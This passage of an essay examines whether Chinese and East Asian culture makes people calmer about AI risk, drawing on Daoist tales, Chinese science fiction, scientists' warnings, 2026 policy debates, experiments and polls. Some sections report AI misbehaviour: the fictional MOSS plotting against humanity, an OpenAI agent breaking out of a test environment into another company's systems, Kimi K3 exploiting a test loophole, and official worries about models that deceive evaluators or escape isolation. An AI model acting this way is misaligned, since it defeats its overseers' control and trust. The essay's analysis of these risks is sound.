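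An AI safety researcher might reply that Zhao has misread the proposal. The aim is for an AI to care about what happens to people, not to want what they want. The usual argument for existential risk also holds that an AI without any human values could be dangerous. Whether or not Zhao is right about the remedy, he is a leading Chinese philosopher who takes the danger seriously.

### Old tales of clever machines

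If the cultural claim were right about China, old Chinese texts should treat artificial beings and ingenious machines with relative ease. The best-known Chinese story about an automaton comes from the *Liezi*, a Daoist text. A craftsman called Yan Shi shows a king a lifelike figure that sings, dances and flirts with the king's concubines. In the version in Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, the king becomes angry and frightened and has the figure dismantled.

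The *Liezi* story resembles a Promethean one until its ending. The king wants to execute Yan Shi, so the terrified Yan Shi takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king examines it and finds that it cannot speak without its heart or see without its liver. Delighted, he asks whether human skill can really equal the work of the Creator, an idea Mary Shelley found frightful, and takes the figure home.

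So this tale supports the cultural claim better than the claim's critics might expect, but it may not be purely Chinese. Many scholars date the surviving *Liezi* to around the fourth century CE, several hundred years after its supposed author, and a very similar story appears in a Buddhist text that came to China from India.

The *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, contains a more hostile view of machines. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old gardener carrying water to his plants in a jar and recommends a well sweep, a pivoting pole with a counterweight that would take far less effort. The gardener already knows about it and would be ashamed to use it. He says that people who use clever machines end up with a "machine heart", a scheming mind that has lost its simplicity. The story may not be a full endorsement of the gardener, since in some translations Confucius later calls him a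 sham.

The gardener fears what the convenience of the well sweep will do to the person who uses it, not that the well sweep will rebel. His worry is closer to Hershock's Buddhist worry about craving than to *The Terminator*. A modern reader could apply his worry to students who let a chatbot write their essays.

The philosopher Mozi objected on more practical grounds. When a craftsman made a wooden bird that stayed in the air for three days, Mozi told him it was worth less than a linchpin for a cart, because real skill is useful to people. Other stories from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) describe self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies. According to *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to a book on AI and Chinese thought, these devices provoked worries about "destruction beyond human control". An essay at Big Think therefore objects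 to Song's explanation of China's calm about AI, because early followers of the schools of thought that Song credits often criticized machines.

Zhang Baichun and Tian Miao, two historians of Chinese science, studied how early thinkers viewed machinery for a chapter of *Imagining AI*. Zhang, who also presented this research at the 2020 workshop, found that Confucian, Daoist and Mohist scholars were apprehensive about new devices, and that people treated automatic machines and weapons as supernatural and therefore suspect. But he rejects the popular theory that this attitude held back Chinese technology, because inventors remained productive under one dynasty after another.

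If centuries of philosophical disapproval did not stop people from building machines, it is hard to see why philosophical openness would decide how people feel about AI today. Critics can't prove much by quoting the gardener either.

Proponents could make a more modest claim, that Chinese people lack a famous story in which an artificial being destroys its maker. The essay *Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?* describes an AI safety founder who opened his pitch to its author with the tale of the Golem. The author, who grew up in China, had never heard a Chinese equivalent. The gods in the author's childhood stories repaired the sky and the sea for people's benefit. One person's memory is weak evidence, but a warning would plausibly feel more foreign to someone who doesn't recognise the story that comes with it.

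### Science fiction and a computer called MOSS

That gap has narrowed, because Chinese audiences now have their own stories about dangerous AI. Wu Yan, a science fiction writer and scholar, surveyed Chinese fiction about AI from ancient tales to the era of Deng Xiaoping for *Imagining AI*. One well-known story from the end of that period is Wei Yahua's *Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus* (1981), in which a scientist marries a perfectly obedient robot. Her obedience harms his character and his work, a danger that would interest anyone who studies how AI systems follow badly chosen instructions.

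Politics makes it harder to infer cultural attitudes from this fiction. In 1983 the government began a campaign against "spiritual pollution" that shut down much of Chinese science fiction for years. A shortage of frightening robots in that decade might be due more to censorship than to Confucian culture.

Chen Qiufan, who used to work in the technology industry, writes about AI as part of an unequal society. He wrote the stories in *AI 2041* (2021), and the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote its essays on the technology. In one story, set in Mumbai, an insurance company's AI raises a family's premiums when their daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. No one programmed it to take caste into account, but it learned from data that the relationship predicted higher risk. In another, an embittered scientist uses swarms of autonomous drones to kill people. Xia Jia's *Goodnight, Melancholy* is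 gentler and follows a depressed woman who lives with companion robots.

None of these fears is uniquely Chinese. British and American writers also worry about discrimination, killer drones and machines as substitutes for friends.

The closest thing to a Chinese Terminator is MOSS, a computer in two of the country's most successful films. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), humanity is moving the planet out of the solar system. When Earth seems doomed, MOSS abandons it to save a space station carrying human embryos, and an astronaut has to destroy MOSS's control room so that a last rescue attempt can go ahead. *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) reveals that MOSS engineered several earlier disasters and has calculated that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

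MOSS bears its makers no grudge, but it pursues a good-sounding goal in a way they would hate, so its story is closer to the technical argument for existential risk than *Frankenstein* is. Huge Chinese audiences enjoyed the films, and a state-owned company helped to make them. A proponent could call MOSS a Western import, since the films borrow from Hollywood and MOSS's red camera eye recalls HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But if imported stories can spread this easily, the absence of a Chinese Golem should have little effect on people under fifty.

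### What Chinese scientists have said and signed

Some senior Chinese scientists worry about AI for much the same reasons as their Western colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sees a paper by the computer scientist Gao Wen and his later lectures on the subject as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks.

The warnings became public and frequent in 2023. In May, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 18 July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, because people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses.

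Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, joined Zhang and several Western scientists in warning in a May 2024 *Science* article that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could end in human extinction. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

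Yao and Zhang have also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in Britain in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving their developers. In Venice in September 2024, participants warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all humanity. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control.

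These scientists refute the strongest form of the cultural claim, since they show that people can grow up with Chinese traditions and without the Bible and still fear an AI catastrophe. Zeng is an especially strong counterexample. He fears extinction even though he has written principles for "harmonious" AI and hopes that humans and machines can live together, the sort of view that proponents of the claim expect to make people calm.

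The scientists' warnings are much weaker evidence of what the average person in China thinks. A few dozen eminent researchers can be worried while most of the public is not. These researchers are also not independent of the Western scientists who agree with them. Yao took his doctorates in the United States and taught at Stanford and Princeton, and Zhang spent years at Microsoft. The Chinese researchers read the same papers and attend the same meetings as their Western colleagues, and they sign statements that Western organisations often help to write. A critic could say that they adopted a Western fear along with Western computer science.

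But this fallback weakens the theory considerably, because if people in Beijing can pick up the worry by reading papers, arguments can spread it without Genesis or *Frankenstein*. The international research community shows that the case for concern can persuade experts from both civilisations, though it doesn't provide independent confirmation from each.

### The dispute of September 2026

The cultural claim returned to the news in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Two weeks later Lily Kuo reported on the Chinese response for The New York Times, in an article that ran in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). To many people in China, doomsday warnings seemed remote and distinctly Western.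 A summary published with the article attributes this scepticism to a Chinese view of AI as part of nature, but also to strict government control and distrust of American motives. To illustrate the faith in that control, Kuo opens with the idea that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that Chen never mentions human extinction and read his main concern as social stability. The essay is more specific and lists six risks. The first is to political security, because hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system and ideology. The other five are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies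 on technology, disruption to social governance, and changes in warfare.

Chen's list of AI risks leaves out extinction, but Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the Communist Party's rule. An American counterintelligence chief might leave out extinction too.

Other official Chinese documents do discuss loss of control. The same month, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Thorbecke reports in a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), that the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. The legal commentator Zheng (2026) adds, in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("How China and the US can cooperate to prevent AI 'loss of control'"), that it covers models that acquire resources without permission, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. These behaviours overlap with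 the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing two years earlier. The first version, from September 2024, had already raised the possibility that AI might one day compete with humans for control.

In a July 2026 speech that the People's Daily quoted in November, President Xi Jinping also asked how humans should live with machines once machines begin to think. He has told President Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control. But such phrases can be ambiguous. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Chinese leaders spent years calling for "controllable" AI when the context suggested they meant control by the Chinese state. The 2026 framework is better evidence because it describes what the AI itself might do.

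Chinese readers could follow the American debate in their own press. Cowhig (2026), in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report of 10 September on Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. On 1 October, Science and Technology Daily asked in the headline of *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) whether AI development should slow down after frequent loss-of-control incidents.

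### Culture, state control or distrust

Within a few years, China went from vague talk of controllable AI to a framework about models that deceive their evaluators, while its philosophical traditions stayed the same. If ancient philosophy were the main cause of China's calm about AI, official attitudes should have changed slowly and had little to do with recent events.

Confidence in the state fits Kuo's account better. A government that can cut off the internet may well believe it can stop a rogue program, but an AI that had copied itself to servers abroad would survive a Chinese blackout. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even Chen, the security minister, doesn't think the state has everything under control. He worries that outsiders could take over the devices on which people run popular AI agents.

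Distrust of American motives, rather than culture, explains why Beijing can regulate AI at home and still dismiss American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Officials suspect that a slowdown would hold China back. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that Chinese developers regard the American panic as hypocrisy. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, interprets the whole debate as a struggle over who writes the rules. Zheng finds it odd that American companies issue warnings and keep racing, and suspects that some use safety to gain an advantage, but he says the incidents are real and that the risk of losing control deserves serious assessment.

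Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested the simpler reason that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies discuss, and that developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. The industry already shows signs of this. Thorbecke cites a warning in a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", and a report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment.

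The American government's behaviour that September is also hard to explain by culture. According to Zheng, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down, said people were exaggerating the risks and insisted the United States must stay ahead. His technology adviser David Sacks dismissed the warnings as doomsday talk. Leaders who think they are in a race have a reason to play down warnings that would slow them down, whatever philosophy or stories they grew up with.

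## Whether attitudes to robots and AI differ as the claim predicts

If the cultural claim is right, ordinary East Asians should feel better about robots and AI than ordinary Westerners do. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires, reaction-time tests, games played for money and conversations with chatbots.

An early survey, published in 2007 by the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, went against the claim. It compared attitudes in several countries, including Japan, China, the United States, Germany and Mexico, and asked about interacting with robots, their influence on society, and the emotions people feel around them. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports that Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese participants worried about what robots would do to society, and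 particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck's team suggested that this was because they had seen more robots and knew their shortcomings. But the team recruited from special-interest groups, such as online robot forums, and the views of Americans who join a robot forum are weak evidence of what other Americans think.

MacDorman's team tried to avoid this problem by emailing random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. They analysed answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. Besides asking direct questions, they used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words or pictures. Someone who associates robots with weapons should sort faster when robots and weapons share a key than when robots and harmless objects do. These tests can pick up associations that a person has absorbed from the surrounding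 culture but doesn't believe. That is usually a drawback, but it is useful here because the cultural claim is about inherited associations.

American and Japanese participants both associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots. About 95% of the Japanese participants were men, so it is fairer to compare only the men. American and Japanese men had identical average scores. Americans associated robots with weapons slightly more strongly than Japanese participants did. When asked directly, Japanese men felt about half a point warmer towards robots than American men on an 11-point scale, though both groups preferred people. The differences mostly went in the direction the claim predicts, but they were small, even though the Japanese participants had far more experience with robots.

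Later studies didn't settle the matter. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, which compares Dutch and Japanese people, notes that most studies found negative attitudes among Japanese people on only one part of the robot questionnaire, and on a different part each time. A review of 50 studies concluded that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France.

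### Experiments that favour the claim

The best experimental evidence for a cultural difference comes from *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025). In 2021 the researchers recruited 600 people in Japan to play one round of a game against either a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In the Trust game, players earn points worth real money. The first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

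Among Americans, 75% chose the fair split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time. Americans cooperated with 49% of humans and 36% of AIs, while Japanese participants cooperated with a little over 40% of each. Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

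This large difference in behaviour fits the idea that Japanese people extend to machines some of the respect they give humans. In the Trust game, the difference remained when the researchers controlled for how religious participants were, so personal piety doesn't explain it, although a religious heritage could still influence people who no longer believe.

Americans were more willing to exploit an AI, but that doesn't mean they feared it more, since someone who thinks of a program as a harmless object has no reason to feel guilty about taking its points. The first player's choice is a better measure of fear, because that player loses money if the AI acts selfishly. In that role, 79% of Japanese participants and 78% of Americans trusted the AI, so Americans were no more afraid of being cheated by it.

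East Asians also seem more comfortable with the idea of befriending a chatbot. In one experiment, 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university read a friendly text conversation and learned that one person in it had felt a strong emotional connection to the other party, which was either a chatbot or a human. Both groups found the chatbot version more unnerving, but the gap was larger among students of European descent (0.99 standard deviations, against 0.62). Among students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born there, as one would expect if growing up in a culture matters. A follow-up with 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States found similar differences between countries.

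In the follow-up, a greater tendency to see human qualities in technology statistically accounted for the East Asian participants' warmer attitudes. This is consistent with techno-animism, but the Canadian experiment measured animist beliefs directly, and the two groups of students didn't differ significantly. So the experiments support a cultural difference but don't show that animism causes it.

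Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 among users in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among users in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If animism made people quicker to see a machine as humanlike, Japan should not be in the same lower-scoring group as Germany. The split looks more like one between richer and poorer countries.

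Most countries had about 100 participants, so their exact order means little, but the gap between the two groups is large. In their explanations, about a third of participants mentioned how well the conversation flowed, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned anything like a soul.

### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

Polls cover many more people than the experiments, but their questions are cruder. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. A person could agree with both. Net excitement is the percentage of people in a country who said excited minus the percentage who said nervous. In Japan, 47% said excited and 31% said nervous, so net excitement was +16 points.

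| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | Net excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | +43 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | +34 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | +18 |
| Peru | 65 | 47 | +18 |
| India | 79 | 63 | +16 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | +16 |
| Mexico | 63 | 51 | +12 |
| Poland | 44 | 37 | +7 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| Italy | 47 | 45 | +2 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | −4 |
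| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | −25 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | −31 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | −31 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | −33 |
| Canada | 26 | 67 | −41 |

The table as a whole doesn't show East and West as opposites, though the 74-point gap between China and the United States, the only two countries Tett compared, could suggest it. Japan, the source of the claim's best stories, is between Peru and Mexico, two mostly Catholic countries, and well behind China and South Korea. Italy and Canada both have a long Christian history, yet they are 43 points apart, three times the gap between Italy and Japan.

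The outliers are the five mainly English-speaking countries, a group Ipsos also highlights in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Biblical religion can't explain why they differ so much from Poland and Mexico. Hollywood is a better candidate, since those five countries share its language, but people in Poland and Mexico also watch films like *The Terminator*.

Japan has the lowest nervousness in the table, which a proponent could fairly cite because the claim is about fear, not excitement. But the figure may partly reflect how Japanese people answer surveys, since some populations agree with statements more readily than others. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes the effect of that habit if it adds the same number of points to both answers, but not if it multiplies them. Japan's two figures add up to 78, while South Korea's add up to 114. Scaling Japan's figures up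 to South Korea's total would make it 69% excited and 45% nervous. Its net excitement would rise to +23, still below South Korea's, and its nervousness would no longer look unusually low.

Germany's figures also add up to 78, so they can be compared with Japan's without such an adjustment. Japan is 20 points ahead, which modestly supports the claim.

### What other polls found

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, not including China. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share in the survey, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Australia, Italy, Brazil and Greece.

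South Korea looks calm in both polls, but Italy is close to neutral in the Ipsos figures and among the most worried countries in Pew's. The questions' wording may explain the difference, since an Italian could like AI products and still dislike the idea of AI spreading through daily life. The gap between English-speaking and other historically Christian countries is therefore less certain than the Ipsos table suggests.

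The same caution applies to East Asian enthusiasm. Pew found no country where more than 30% of adults were mainly excited about AI, so at least half of South Koreans were neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned. In the Ipsos survey, by contrast, 74% of South Koreans said that AI products excite them.

The polls also reach different people. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China, India and Peru its samples are more urban and educated than the general population. Pew, which interviewed people by phone or face to face in most countries, found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, so online polls probably overstate enthusiasm most where fewer people use the internet heavily. Translation may also affect the results, because the words for "nervous" in Japanese, Thai and English may differ in strength.

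*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a more recent Gallup poll, which found that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries taken together, though worry is high in Western countries. The high level of worry in the West fits the claim, but the poll doesn't show that religion or stories caused it.

None of these questions measures belief in an AI catastrophe. A person can hold that belief and still be excited about AI products, and many nervous Americans may be thinking about scams or their electricity bills instead.

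### Measuring religion directly

If religion makes people fear AI, it should predict differences in attitude between individuals as well as between countries. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) comes closer to testing this than the commercial polls do. It uses data from the World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan and the United States, were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 57% of those who chose an answer said it was good.

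Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The most favourable group was secular, with 62% calling AI good for humanity, but three religious groups were close behind at 60–61%. The least favourable group, at 49%, was also religious, while one of the most secular groups was at only 54%. Differences between the groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in answers about AI.

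They also grouped countries by values, and the group most favourable to AI was Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where an average of 66% of those with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. These are Muslim-majority countries, and Islam is as firmly monotheistic as Christianity. If setting humans apart from the rest of creation made people fear intelligent machines, these countries should be among the most worried. The average leaves out people who had not heard of AI or gave no opinion, which matters particularly in Egypt and Indonesia and makes the result a little less striking.

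Japan and Taiwan were in a more secular group with the United States, Canada and Sweden. So on the values the survey measured, Japan resembles the countries that the cultural claim contrasts it with.

The belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. Religion might shape this belief, and a survey taken at one point in time can't rule that out, but the weak and inconsistent results for religion itself make it less likely.

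Comparing Christians and non-Christians in South Korea would be a sharper test. Both groups are large, and they live under the same government, in the same economy, and watch many of the same films. If the cultural claim is right, Korean Christians should be noticeably more afraid of AI. To test the influence of stories, researchers could show people randomly chosen films and question them some weeks later. Asking people which films they have seen would not be enough, because those who already fear AI may be more drawn to films about killer robots.

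### Economics, trust and government

Several other differences between countries, such as economic growth, could produce the same pattern in the polls. People who have seen wages rise as new technology arrived have reason to expect the same from AI. This would help explain why China and South Korea are more excited than Japan, whose economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s. If Shinto were the cause, Japan would be more excited than the other two. Growth also fits Poland's lead over Germany, but not the size of China's lead over Poland.

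Attitudes to AI also depend on what people expect it to do to jobs, including other people's. According to Ipsos, Americans were the most likely of the 32 populations to think AI would make their country's economy worse, but American workers were less likely than workers worldwide to expect AI to replace them. Many seem to be worried about what will happen to everyone else. Their worry may come partly from having less job security than Japan's large manufacturers offered.

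Ipsos attributes American pessimism largely to distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Consistent with this, Pew found that 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and that people who are enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it. But enthusiasm could also lead to trust, since someone who already likes AI may think it needs little regulation and so find it easy to believe that the government will do enough.

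Ageing is a less convincing explanation. Japan and South Korea need workers and carers, which gives them a reason to welcome automation, but Italy and Germany have old populations too. Pew also found that older adults were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of its 25 countries, so ageing may make a society less favourable to AI even as it increases the need for it.

Governments also try to change what people think. So Young Kim's chapter on South Korea in *Imagining AI* examines policy debates that treat AI as a means of national development. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a national hero, in Seoul, and within days the government announced a large investment in AI. It treated the defeat mainly as a warning about falling behind. If many South Koreans saw it the same way, some of the excitement in the polls may be urgency, which would fit with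 40% of them also feeling nervous.

These explanations overlap, and a few dozen countries are too few to separate them, but trends over time help somewhat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Old traditions might help explain why some countries started higher than others, but they can't explain such a large rise in Germany in three years.
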